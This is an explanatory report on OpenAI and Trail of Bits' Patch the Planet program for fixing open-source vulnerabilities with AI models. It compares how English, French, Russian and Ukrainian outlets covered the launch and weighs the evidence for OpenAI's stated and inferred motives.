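# How the press received OpenAI's Patch the Planet, and what OpenAI gains from it

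## What OpenAI and Trail of Bits announced

Patch the Planet is a program in which security engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software, working with its maintainers. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched it on 22 June 2026. Most news outlets relayed the announcement. Some also read it as a signal to the market and a jab at OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

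### Open-source software and its maintainers

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Companies build it into their products because it is free and saves them from writing the same code themselves, but their products also inherit its flaws. Black Duck, a firm that audits software, found open-source components in 98% of the 947 codebases it analysed for its 2026 report, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck 2026 OSSRA Report*. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) reports that the mean number of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) per codebase rose from 280 to 581 in a year, though a few extreme cases pull that average up.

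Often only a handful of people write this code. In one dataset behind the Linux Foundation's *A Summary of Census II*, 136 developers accounted for more than 80% of the lines added to the top 50 packages. Each project has maintainers, who decide what goes into it and answer its bug reports. An employer or sponsor pays some of them for this work, and many do it in their spare time.

The usual example of the risk is log4j, a free component that records what a Java program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature from a community member that contained a serious flaw. An attacker who could get a chosen line of text into the log could make the machine run their own code. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November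 2021. Normally a project then keeps the flaw secret until a fix is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. But this flaw became public on 9 December, before the fix did, and the foundation rushed out an upgrade the next day. Within five days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

Nobody had a list of where log4j was used, so organisations had to search their own systems before they could repair them. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry. The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through log4j and found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. It still concluded that the volunteer community lacked the means to have experts audit its code, and called for shared funding and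 security help.

Language models have since added to the load. The fullest record comes from Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead developer of cURL, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 cURL paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg credits the scheme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports were once genuine, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people were submitting plausible but unchecked text written by language models. Three or four members of the security team each spent at least half an hour, and sometimes three hours, on every report. cURL stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Other projects that pay bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports.

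Within months, Stenberg's complaint had shifted from the quality of the reports to their number. In April the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted him on a "plain security report tsunami", with less rubbish and many good reports. On one day in May cURL received 18, which Stenberg compared to two months' worth two years earlier (*Daniel's week*, 18 May 2026). By the end of that month the average was more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists what he has to do for each one: verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch (the change that fixes the flaw), work out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory, and keep the reporter and the team informed. If a report is false, he can at least skip the later steps. He wished more of the companies that depend on cURL would help pay for its upkeep, but had "no illusions" that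 they would. A better filter for bad reports would have helped him a great deal in 2025, but it could no longer remove most of the work of handling reports.

### How an engagement works

The first week covered 19 projects, and more than 30 had signed up by the launch. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) lists cURL, the Go and Python languages, the python.org website, the cryptography library pyca/cryptography, the code-signing project Sigstore, the web library aiohttp, and the server programs NATS and freenginx. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* adds urllib3, PyPI, SimpleX, Valkey and RustCrypto.

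An engagement starts with a conversation in which maintainers explain what they need and where extra effort would be most useful, such as checking suspected flaws, writing patches, or improving the automatic tests that run on every change. A Trail of Bits engineer then spends a full week on the code, according to Trail of Bits' own page for the program, *From the maintainers*.

The search relies heavily on the models. One technique is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd or malformed inputs until something breaks. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library, without telling it how. The model set up a complete fuzzing lab in under a day. The firm estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks.

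In another technique, software reads the public record of a past vulnerability, extracts the pattern of the mistake and looks for it in other code. Further model runs then filter out duplicates and likely errors. The engineers also ran several implementations of one standard on the same inputs and looked for different results, which suggest that at least one implementation may be wrong. The comparison exposed an encryption bug in pyca/cryptography.

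Engineers then triage the results by reproducing each suspected flaw, comparing it with the project's documentation and threat model (a statement of which attacks the software is supposed to withstand), removing duplicates and correcting the severity. OpenAI concedes that its models produce many false positives, and Trail of Bits found that the models rate everything as critical without guidance.

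A later case at cURL illustrates the work left to maintainers when a scanner's findings go straight to them. In November 2026, an automated service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single e-mail. Stenberg's team had to sort them, confirming five and classing 36 as ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg judged the reports high quality but said bugs were labelled vulnerabilities far too readily.

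After the review, the engineers write and test a fix and usually submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can merge or reject. At aiohttp, however, Trail of Bits reported a cluster of flaws privately, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. At python.org, the engineers also installed a scanner that checks the site's build process for insecure settings. Details of serious flaws stay in each project's private channels until a fix is released, and the maintainers make the final decisions on patches and disclosure.

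cURL's turn came before the public launch, so there is an account of it from the receiving end that owes nothing to the publicity. An engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in early June and delivered 22 issues. Stenberg, in *Daniel's week*, of 12 June 2026, wrote that his team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and "a few false positives". Human review had evidently not caught every error. The list also gave the team, in his words, "a little more to work on", at a time when it already had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. This is one project, and an unusually well-examined one, but the help did arrive there as additional work.

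Four organisations share the labour:

- OpenAI supplies the models and the money. Sherrets and Singh, in *Patch the Planet*, HackerOne's announcement of its part, state plainly that OpenAI funds the program. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page puts its commitment to open-source security at $17 million in credits and direct support, a sum that also covers work outside Patch the Planet.
- Trail of Bits provides the engineers who search, check and patch. It committed its whole security research staff to the opening phase.
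- HackerOne, which runs a platform for vulnerability reports, handles intake, triage and tracking in one place.
- Calif, a security research firm, carries out additional searches. Using the later model GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a critical flaw in the web language PHP, as OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October 2026 describes. The security company Wiz discovered the flaw independently, and PHP's own maintainers led the repair.

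### Daybreak and the other launches of the day

Patch the Planet is part of Daybreak, the cybersecurity program OpenAI announced in May. Daybreak relies on a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Because attackers could also use a model that finds flaws for defenders, OpenAI's general models refuse some security requests, and the company reserves more permissive versions for organisations it has vetted. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* describes three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

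On 22 June, OpenAI announced four things in a post titled *Daybreak* (OpenAI, 2026). One was an updated plug-in for Codex Security, its tool for scanning code, checking suspected vulnerabilities and drafting patches. The plug-in makes those functions available in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and can also work through a backlog of findings from other scanners.

OpenAI also announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, still available only to verified defenders. The May preview differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less often, but the June model was also more capable. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on ExploitGym, which requires turning a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on that test and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%.

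Under the new Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike could build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the products they sell, without giving their customers the model itself. Patch the Planet came last in the list. Journalists learned about the free help for volunteers and the new tools for business on the same day, and partly from the same document, which helps explain why some of them looked for a commercial purpose in the free help.

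Comparisons with Anthropic were already common by then. In April, Anthropic had released a limited preview of Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability, and given selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. In May, about six weeks before Patch the Planet was announced, Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* and IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* both presented Daybreak as an answer to Mythos.

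### Stated reasons and inferred motives

OpenAI gives two main reasons for the program. The first is that "discovery alone does not protect users", because a flaw stays dangerous until someone has confirmed it, written a fix, tested it and got it into the software people run. The second is that maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, and OpenAI argues that putting engineers between the models and the projects will take work off them. The *Daybreak* post adds a broader principle that powerful defensive tools should not stay "in the hands of a few". This is slightly at odds with OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users.

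Trail of Bits, which has worked with open-source projects for more than a decade, argues that finding bugs is now easy, but that confirming them, rating them correctly and writing patches that maintainers will accept still take expertise, which the firm offers. It openly names "frontier models like GPT-5.5-Cyber" as the source of a "firehose" of findings, so OpenAI is paying to relieve a problem that models of the kind it sells helped to create. Because OpenAI funds the work, Trail of Bits is not an independent judge of the program's merits. But its account of the shortage of people to do this work agrees with what Stenberg wrote in May, when he had no launch to promote.

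These are stated reasons, the purposes the companies give for the program. An inferred motive is a purpose that someone else attributes to them. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* asks how OpenAI hopes to put "a positive spin" on AI's effect on open-source security. That may well be one of OpenAI's aims, but its announcement doesn't say so, and a reader would need an argument to conclude it.

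Stated reasons and inferred motives need different evidence. A quotation is enough to establish a stated reason, and the program can then be checked against it by seeing whether flaws get fixed and whether maintainers have less work. The best evidence for an inferred motive would be internal documents or testimony from people who took part in the decision. Without those, the remaining evidence is OpenAI's conduct, which is informative only where the rival explanations predict different things. A free subscription helps a volunteer maintainer and can also win OpenAI a user, so it fits either explanation. A rule requiring projects to keep using OpenAI's tools would be hard to explain as help. A journalist's opinion that the launch was aimed at Anthropic is an interpretation, and it becomes evidence only if a source or a fact supports it.

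The timing of Patch the Planet is especially easy to read too much into. It came about two months after Mythos, as one would expect of a competitor's reply, but also within weeks of the heaviest load of security reports that cURL had ever had.

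## News reports based on the announcement: Engadget and the trade press

Journalists covering the launch had three main documents to work from: OpenAI's post on Patch the Planet, its broader *Daybreak* post of the same day, and Trail of Bits' account of the first week. Most of the articles summarise one or more of these. Few contain an interview, and nearly all their facts about the program come from the companies that run it. This comparison covers about a dozen accessible reports, not all the coverage.

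### Engadget's article

Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, published on 23 June 2026, is a short news report. It opens with the partnership and Trail of Bits' decision to commit its whole security research organisation. It then describes the firm's "firehose" of findings and the plan for researchers to check them before maintainers see them.

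Engadget next reports that the first week turned up "hundreds of legitimate bugs and 51 issues", of which 19 were already fixed. It then names nine participating projects and adds that more will join.

Engadget mentioned motive only near the end of its report, where it said as background that OpenAI launched Daybreak in May "in response to Anthropic's Project Glasswing". It gave no source, and neither of OpenAI's posts of 22 June mentions Anthropic. Engadget had made much the same claim in May, when its headline called Daybreak a response to the Mythos model. Glasswing began in April, so the dates are consistent with the claim, but they are equally consistent with OpenAI already preparing Daybreak when Anthropic announced Glasswing. The claim is also about Daybreak as a whole, so it is even weaker evidence of why OpenAI added free help for open-source projects six weeks later.

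Engadget quoted no maintainer and no outside critic. Ten days before the launch, cURL maintainer Stenberg had described on his blog what Trail of Bits delivered to the project, including false positives. Engadget listed cURL first among the participants but did not mention his account, and neither did the trade reports that named cURL.

Engadget also left out that OpenAI funds the work, so its readers got Trail of Bits' description of the problem without learning who pays the firm to solve it. OpenAI's *Daybreak* post states that the company is funding the researchers, but Engadget may have relied on the *Patch the Planet* post, which omits this and lists the same nine projects in the same order as Engadget's article.

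### The trade press

The *Daybreak* post has a shorter list of participants, with five names, and much more about products for companies. Several trade reports followed it.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) appeared on launch day and drew on both posts. It has no interviews but explains the reasoning better than most reports. OpenAI had cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. SiliconANGLE used the figure to explain why more bug reports alone would lengthen these small teams' backlogs without improving security.

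SiliconANGLE also added its own observation that the timing was "notable" because Anthropic's security-capable models had been "sidelined", which left OpenAI room to press its case. It gave no source for this and did not explain what had happened. WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* confirms the event, reporting that Anthropic had pulled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, earlier in June after the White House imposed export controls on them.

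OpenAI and Trail of Bits must have arranged the program before Anthropic withdrew those models. Anthropic announced them only on 9 June, and by 12 June Trail of Bits had already delivered its findings to cURL after a week's work. The withdrawal could still have influenced the launch date or the publicity. SiliconANGLE's remark is consistent with this, since it describes an opportunity for OpenAI, not a plan to exploit one.

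In *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*, published in Infosecurity Magazine, Mascellino (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's benchmark figures came from its own testing. This modest caveat is useful because several other outlets repeated the 85.6% score on CyberGym without it. Mascellino ended by noting that Anthropic had launched a "comparable" program, Glasswing, in April, but, unlike Engadget, did not present one launch as the cause of the other. The article has no interviews and no first-week results.

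ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* consists largely of OpenAI's own words. The only other person it quotes is Ryan Kalember, chief strategy officer of the security company Proofpoint, who welcomed the chance to use GPT-5.5 in Proofpoint's products. Proofpoint was a launch partner in OpenAI's scheme for security vendors, so Kalember had a commercial interest in it, and his statement was about that scheme, not Patch the Planet. Neither ITPro's article nor SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* raised doubts, although SecurityWeek was careful to present the shift from finding flaws to fixing them as OpenAI's argument.

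The Scottish site DIGIT came closest to irony when Turner, in *OpenAI Launches New Tools for AI-Powered Cybersecurity Patching*, called the *Daybreak* post "very aspirationally titled". The description is fair, since the post's headline promises tools to secure every organisation in the world. Turner also kept OpenAI's caveat that benchmark scores are only one sign of whether a model can find real flaws and help fix them. SiliconANGLE and SecurityWeek printed scores without that caveat.

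The Hacker News (2026) added the most material from outside the companies. It cited a May warning from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security that attackers with little expertise could use public AI models, and a joint warning by intelligence agencies from five countries. It also described a 29-year-old flaw in Squid, a program that relays web traffic, as an example of what AI can uncover. The warnings support OpenAI's premise that defenders have less time than before to fix flaws, but The Hacker News offered no evidence on whether Patch the Planet helps maintainers.

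Priyadarshini's Digital Trends article, *The maker of ChatGPT wants to make open-source projects less of a...*, probably draws on the same two interviews as WIRED's, in which case the two articles are not separate testimony. It paraphrases Fouad Matin, OpenAI's technical lead for cybersecurity, and Dan Guido, chief executive of Trail of Bits, without indicating where they had spoken, and their remarks match the interviews in WIRED. It also shares two details with WIRED that the companies' launch posts lack: a fifth of Trail of Bits' workforce took part in the opening sprint, and OpenAI had subsidised about 20 trillion tokens' worth of Codex Security use. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of a model.

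Two other reports got the division of labour wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* credits "OpenAI security researchers" with checking the findings, but Trail of Bits does most of that work. The mistake is understandable, since OpenAI's *Daybreak* post uses the phrase "our security researchers". The magazine Open Source For You made a more serious mistake by describing AI that automatically builds, tests and applies security fixes. This leaves out both the engineers who review each finding and the maintainers who decide whether to accept a patch. The engineers' review is the main thing OpenAI offers to maintainers who are tired of machine-written reports.

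### Reports in other languages

*OpenAI mobilise l'IA pour corriger les failles open source* (2026), from ICTjournal in French-speaking Switzerland, closely summarizes OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post, without interviews or objections. It is unusually careful about attribution, calling the program's purpose its "objectif déclaré" (stated aim). It also puts the claim about GPT-5.5-Cyber's work on the Linux kernel in the conditional mood, which French journalists use for unconfirmed reports. The byline credits Alexia Muanza and "NetzKI Bot" (KI is the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence).

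Two reports from further east did express doubt. Antipov (2026), in *OpenAI*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, wrote that it was unclear how the initiative would grow and how many projects it could reach. The rest of the headline is livelier than the text, with a promise that specially hired people will save the digital foundation from the paranoia of algorithms. Dmytro Syzov, writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA in *OpenAI хоче знаходити та виправляти помилки у відкритому коді* (2026) ("OpenAI wants to find and fix errors in open code"), also found it unclear how the program would work in the long term or whether it would expand.

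The two writers do not seem to have reached this doubt independently. Syzov's text is nearly a translation of TechCrunch's *OpenAI launches new initiative to help find and patch open-source bugs* (2026), and includes its remark that the program's name is a none-too-subtle play on a slogan from the 1995 film *Hackers*. Antipov linked to OpenAI's announcement but referred to a "source" that discusses log4j and Anthropic's Mythos. Both appear in Syzov's version of the TechCrunch report, but neither is in OpenAI's announcement. So the doubt about scale in the English, Russian and Ukrainian coverage very likely comes from one journalist's interpretation of the launch.

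### How outlets restated the first-week figures

The original figures come from Trail of Bits' launch post, in which the firm reported hundreds of bugs across 19 projects. It counted 64 pull requests, 37 of them merged, and 51 issues, 19 of them closed with a fix. Trail of Bits (2026) also published an itemised list that gives nearly every entry's reference number on GitHub, where the projects handle their code. Outsiders could therefore check the exact counts but not the "hundreds", because many findings were still in private channels. Trail of Bits warned that the public tally understated its work for the same reason.

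OpenAI and the press restated the results in these ways:

| Source | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | hundreds of bugs; 51 issues filed | 37 of 64 pull requests merged; 19 issues closed with a fix |
| OpenAI, *Patch the Planet* | hundreds of "security issues" | dozens of patches merged |
| OpenAI, *Daybreak* | hundreds of "issues for review" | dozens of patches merged |
| Engadget | hundreds of "legitimate bugs" and 51 issues | 19 issues |
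| SiliconANGLE | hundreds of issues | dozens of patches merged |
| Help Net Security | hundreds of "potential issues" | dozens of fixes merged |
| Priyadarshini | hundreds of bugs | dozens of patches |
| ICTjournal | hundreds of security problems | several dozen fixes merged |
| Open Source For You | hundreds of technical flaws | dozens of "official software patches" |

Trail of Bits called the findings bugs, while OpenAI, on the same day, called them both "security issues" and "issues for review". A bug is any error in a program, and many bugs don't affect security. An issue for review may turn out not to be an error at all. Help Net Security reflected that uncertainty by calling the findings "potential", but Engadget called them "legitimate". Engadget's word has some basis, since engineers had checked what they submitted, but Trail of Bits did not apply it to the hundreds of findings. Ten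 days before the launch, cURL was treating only one of its 22 reported items as a confirmed vulnerability.

Engadget's phrase "bugs and 51 issues" is also confusing, because it makes an issue sound like a second kind of flaw. On GitHub, an issue is an entry in a project's public list of problems and requests. The 51 issues were reports of things the engineers had found, so at least some presumably describe bugs already among the "hundreds". Engadget left out the pull requests, so its readers would take 19 as the number of fixes, although projects had merged 37 changes.

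Bugs found, issues filed and patches merged count different steps of the work, and the totals cannot simply be added together. Entries in Trail of Bits' list show why:

- At NATS, the engineers filed an issue about account updates that left an old authorisation setting active. A pull request to clear the setting was then merged. This one flaw counts once among the issues and once among the pull requests.
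- The eight fixes at aiohttp answered private reports, so they count as merged changes with no public issue beside them.
- freenginx closed five issues with a fix, yet the list has no merged pull request for it. The fixes evidently reached the code by another route.
- Go's maintainers asked for issues only and no patches. Their project therefore accounts for 18 of the 32 issues still open at the launch, and for none of the pull requests.

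The success rate from Engadget's numbers, 19 fixes out of 51 issues, looks low partly because the reports were new and more than half of the unfixed issues belonged to Go, a project that had chosen to write its own patches.

Trail of Bits wrote that it "showed up with the patches", but its engineers wrote at most 28 of the 37 it reported as merged. According to the firm's own list, aiohttp's maintainers wrote eight and a maintainer of go-jose, a library for signed and encrypted data, wrote a ninth, all in response to the firm's reports.

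Many of those changes were not security fixes. Trail of Bits says the merged work included tests, fuzzing tools, automatic scanning, fixes for incorrect results and features that maintainers had been meaning to add. The largest group, ten changes, went to a RustCrypto library for arithmetic on the very large numbers used in encryption. Most of them correct errors or tighten checks, and one adds support for a way of storing data. At python.org, one change installed the scanner, and another made a release script stop when a step failed.

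This follows from letting maintainers set the priorities. A maintainer may want a better test suite more than another bug fix, since tests can catch later mistakes. Trail of Bits suggested that its best contributions were "not even bug or security fixes". In Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored: Trail of Bits and OpenAI patch the planet* (2026), a podcast interview labelled as sponsored, Guido similarly said that the engineers were spending as much time on development practices and design as on finding and fixing bugs. But "dozens of patches" in a security article will suggest dozens of fixed vulnerabilities to most readers. Trail of Bits published no breakdown at the launch showing how many of the 37 fixed a vulnerability.

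A figure about OpenAI's other work also changed meaning in the press. In the *Daybreak* post, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed, and that over 500,000 had "automatically been determined to be fixed". SecurityWeek reported the second number as findings "resolved automatically", which suggests that software fixed the flaws, when OpenAI had said only that software judged them fixed. Help Net Security and DIGIT kept the distinction, but OpenAI's own graphic blurs it with the caption "500K+ Fixed findings". Both numbers describe Codex Security, which OpenAI had been testing since March, and neither measures Patch the Planet.

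The reports also differ on dnsmasq, a small program that handles network addresses. The Hacker News credited Daybreak with finding six vulnerabilities in dnsmasq but listed only four identifiers. SiliconANGLE reported that Codex had flagged patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities that later received identifiers and fixes. SiliconANGLE's account is more limited and explains both numbers.

### Trail of Bits' selection of press coverage

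Trail of Bits lists nine headlines under "In the press" on its page for the program, including those from Engadget, SiliconANGLE, SecurityWeek and Help Net Security. The list also includes less flattering pieces, such as TechCrunch's report, which expresses doubt about scale, and WIRED's, whose headline presents the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's Mythos. It omits Mascellino's article, which contains a reminder about the benchmarks, and all the reports in other languages.

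Trail of Bits's list of nine headlines is poor evidence of how the press as a whole received the program, because the firm had no reason to look for hostile coverage and publicise it. At least four of the nine articles restate what the companies had published, without an interview or a maintainer's account to test it against, so they are not independent checks on what the program achieved.

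## BeGeek and TechCrunch: a useful program and a message to the market

BeGeek, a French site about technology, video games and popular culture, covered the launch on 24 June 2026 in Jordan Servan's *OpenAI veut “patcher la planète” du logiciel libre* (2026) ("OpenAI wants to 'patch the planet' of free software"). The article is short, with no interviews, no list of participating projects and none of the first-week figures. Servan approves of the program but thinks OpenAI was also addressing the market and its rival Anthropic. Much of the article's material overlaps with a report that the American site TechCrunch had published two days earlier.

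### The need and the design

Servan starts with the familiar argument for such a program, that the industry relies on open-source projects run by small teams with little time or money. Servan adds that oversight is uneven, so flaws slip through. The article's only example is log4j, where a flaw in one tool shook "toute une chaîne logicielle" (a whole chain of software).

The official US inquiry into log4j came to much the same view. But log4j illustrates only half of the problem that Patch the Planet addresses. Its flaw was in the code for eight years before anyone reported it, so the project needed more people looking for flaws. By 2026 cURL had the opposite problem of too many reports. Servan mentions this only in passing, when reporting that OpenAI does not want to add "une couche de bruit" (a layer of noise).

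Servan calls the design clever on paper ("Sur le papier, c'est malin"). Servan's description closely follows OpenAI's. OpenAI listed engineers who review findings and help with patches, followed by reusable workflows that keep improving security "after the first fixes land". Servan gives the same steps in the same order and ends with "après les premières corrections" ("after the first fixes").

"On paper" is a reasonable caution, but some evidence was already available. Servan writes about the use of OpenAI's tools in the future tense, although the first week's results and Stenberg's account of what cURL received were public by 24 June.

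### A signal to the market

The last part of the article is headed "Un vrai besoin, mais aussi un signal envoyé au marché" (a real need, but also a signal sent to the market). Servan doesn't say which market this is. Under this heading, Servan mentions no customers, prices or investors, and the only other company mentioned is Anthropic, so the "signal" seems to be about OpenAI's position against a competitor.

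Telecompaper gave a more literal market reading that day in *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme*. The headline refers to the scheme for security vendors, and the summary adds GPT-5.5-Cyber and the Codex Security plug-in but not Patch the Planet. Servan, by contrast, saw a market signal in the free program and left out the commercial launches that accompanied it.

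The view that Patch the Planet is a message to the market is more convincing when the free program is considered alongside OpenAI's commercial offer. By August, OpenAI was describing Patch the Planet on its Daybreak page directly below an invitation to organisations to "Work with a Daybreak partner". A company shopping for security tools would find an example there of what OpenAI's models can do. So OpenAI uses the program to promote its business. This is weaker evidence of why it started the program, because companies usually advertise good work whatever their reasons for doing it.

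Trail of Bits also promoted the launch by sponsoring the Risky Bulletin interview with its chief executive on 23 June. The firm had its own services to advertise, and the program needed publicity so that maintainers would apply.

Servan explains the message to the market through the debate about Mythos. People feared that such models could find bugs automatically and then help to build exploits, which are working attacks that use those bugs. Servan notes that automated cybercrime is old, but these tools could make it much simpler. OpenAI "retourne la formule" (turns the formula around) and "la vend" (sells it) as a way to close holes instead of opening them. "Sells" is figurative here, since the maintainers pay nothing.

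OpenAI has reversed the formula less completely than this suggests. Its engineers often have to show that an attack works to be sure a flaw is serious, and OpenAI advertises that ability in its launch post. It reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber generated 24 exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. These exploits would let someone with an ordinary account gain greater control of the machine. OpenAI presents them as discoveries for defenders to fix, but the same skill would be useful to an attacker.

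Anthropic also intended Mythos for defence, through Project Glasswing, but Servan never mentions the project. BeGeek's readers could easily conclude that Anthropic had built a tool for attacking software and OpenAI had responded with a program to repair it. Techzine did mention Glasswing, and described the two companies as doing much the same thing, each letting a select group hunt for vulnerabilities with its most advanced model.

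### Doubts about duration and scale

Servan adds that it remains unknown how long the program will last ("Reste une inconnue, la durée") and unclear how it could scale up ("monter en charge").

OpenAI's own announcement gave good grounds for the doubt about how long the program would last. OpenAI wrote of an "initial surge" and "future rounds" but gave no end date or budget. Trail of Bits has other clients and could hardly keep its whole research staff on the program forever, and neither company explained how many engineers would stay after the surge.

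Trail of Bits also reported a growing waitlist beyond the projects that had already joined, which shows that more maintainers wanted help than the engineers could serve at once. Because the engineers checked every security issue by hand, taking on many more projects would require more engineers, fewer findings per project or less checking.

The companies' answer was to leave projects with tools that they could run themselves. Trail of Bits found that removing duplicate reports is easy to automate, since even simple AI tools do it well. Filtering out false reports and correcting exaggerated severity ratings are harder, because both depend on what each project counts as a flaw. The firm got its best results where projects had written this down. At pyca/cryptography, the project's security documentation sharply reduced false reports. This approach could reach more projects than week-long visits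 by engineers, but in many projects the same few maintainers will have to write the documents.

On the developer's blog maxrave.dev, *OpenAI expands Daybreak as Patch the Planet and new cyber tooling spread* similarly questioned whether the program would grow beyond "an initial showcase set" and suggested judging it by merged fixes and adoption by maintainers. The blog carries little authority, but those measures are sensible. The program did grow, and Trail of Bits later listed 72 codebases under review.

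### The jab at Anthropic

Servan ends by saying that OpenAI's intention and message are "lisible" (easy to read): to help open source and, "au passage" (in passing), send Anthropic "une petite pique concurrentielle" (a small competitive jab).

The article contains no evidence that OpenAI intended the jab, and OpenAI's launch posts do not mention Anthropic. Servan infers it from the context, since OpenAI launched the program when people were worrying about its rival's model. That makes the interpretation plausible, but "easy to read" is too confident when OpenAI had not expressed such an intention.

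### What "pas anodin" means

The line under BeGeek's headline calls the launch "Un move utile, et pas anodin" (a useful move, and not "anodin"). Le Robert's *Synonyms of anodin, anodine* gives two senses of "anodin", harmless and unimportant. Larousse's thesaurus entry *anodin* lists "dangereux" (dangerous) among the opposites of the first and "considérable" among the opposites of the second. "Pas anodin" could therefore be a warning or a remark on the launch's importance.

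Servan's article supports the second reading. A "move" is an event, and Larousse's *Traduction de anodin* translates "anodin" as "meaningless, insignificant" when it describes an event. Servan also joins the two halves with "et" (and), whereas a writer who meant "useful but dangerous" would more naturally have used "mais" (but). Nothing in the article suggests that the program could hurt maintainers or the people who use their software.

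"Not insignificant" is still a little flat. The phrase is a litotes, a figure of speech that uses weakened words to suggest more than they state, as the Office québécois de la langue française's *litote* explains. It often takes the form of a denial, as when someone says "I'm not an idiot" to mean "I'm intelligent". Servan's denial suggests that the launch means something beyond the help itself, namely the signal to the market and the jab that the last part of the article describes. "A useful move, and a telling one" would come close in English.

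"Not innocuous" would make the line sound considerably more suspicious. Merriam-Webster defines *innocuous* mainly as "harmless" and "inoffensive", so an English reader would take the phrase to mean that the program might do damage. Dictionary.com lists "not significant" as a third sense, which a translator could cite, but its example is a dull novel and few readers would think of that sense first. The case for "not inoffensive" is slightly stronger, since a jab might annoy Anthropic, but the worst that Servan attributes to OpenAI is a small dig at a competitor.

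### What BeGeek shares with TechCrunch

Syzov's Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report preserves several of its distinctive points. Four of them recur in BeGeek:

- The program's name plays on "Hack the planet", the slogan from the film *Hackers*.
- log4j serves as the example of what one flaw in open-source software can do.
- Mythos is part of the background.
- It is unclear how the program will work in the long term or how it might grow.

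None of these four points is in OpenAI's or Trail of Bits' launch post. Servan credits no other outlet, but very probably worked from TechCrunch's report, published two days earlier, or from a text based on it. Servan could have thought of some of the points independently, since log4j is the usual example and the article calls the pun "assez évident" (fairly obvious), but all four are unlikely to appear in one short article by coincidence.

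BeGeek's doubt about duration and scale therefore adds no independent opinion to TechCrunch's, and neither did the Russian and Ukrainian reports. Still, anyone can check the doubt against OpenAI's announcement, so it doesn't depend on how many outlets share it.

The jab at Anthropic also had precedents. Engadget had tied Daybreak to Project Glasswing a day before Servan's article. In France, Le Monde Informatique's *Face à Mythos 5, OpenAI lance une version enrichie de GPT-5.5-Cyber* ("Facing Mythos 5, OpenAI launches an enhanced version of GPT-5.5-Cyber") used the same rivalry in its headline, but to compare two models that do similar work. Servan applied the idea to the free help for maintainers, but added no fact or argument that would make the article separate evidence. The article mostly contributes its tone, which is friendly but slightly skeptical.

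### From a benefit to a motive

Readings like Servan's can easily grow into a stronger claim that Servan does not make, that OpenAI created the program for the sake of its image. Written out, the argument is:

1. Patch the Planet improves OpenAI's image.
2. OpenAI could see in advance that it would.
3. Therefore OpenAI created the program in order to improve its image.

The second premise is hard to doubt, since companies know that giving away help tends to look good. But the two premises show only that OpenAI had a reason to act, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a motivating reason causes the action. According to the Internet Encyclopedia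 of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought nothing else could explain how people can have many reasons for what they do, yet only one is the reason they did it.

A company's motive is harder to identify because several people take part in a decision and may agree to it for different reasons. Someone at OpenAI may have wanted to help maintainers while a colleague wanted good publicity. So the argument needs evidence that concern for its image affected what OpenAI did, for instance that it would not have paid for the work without the publicity, or that it designed the program differently because of it.

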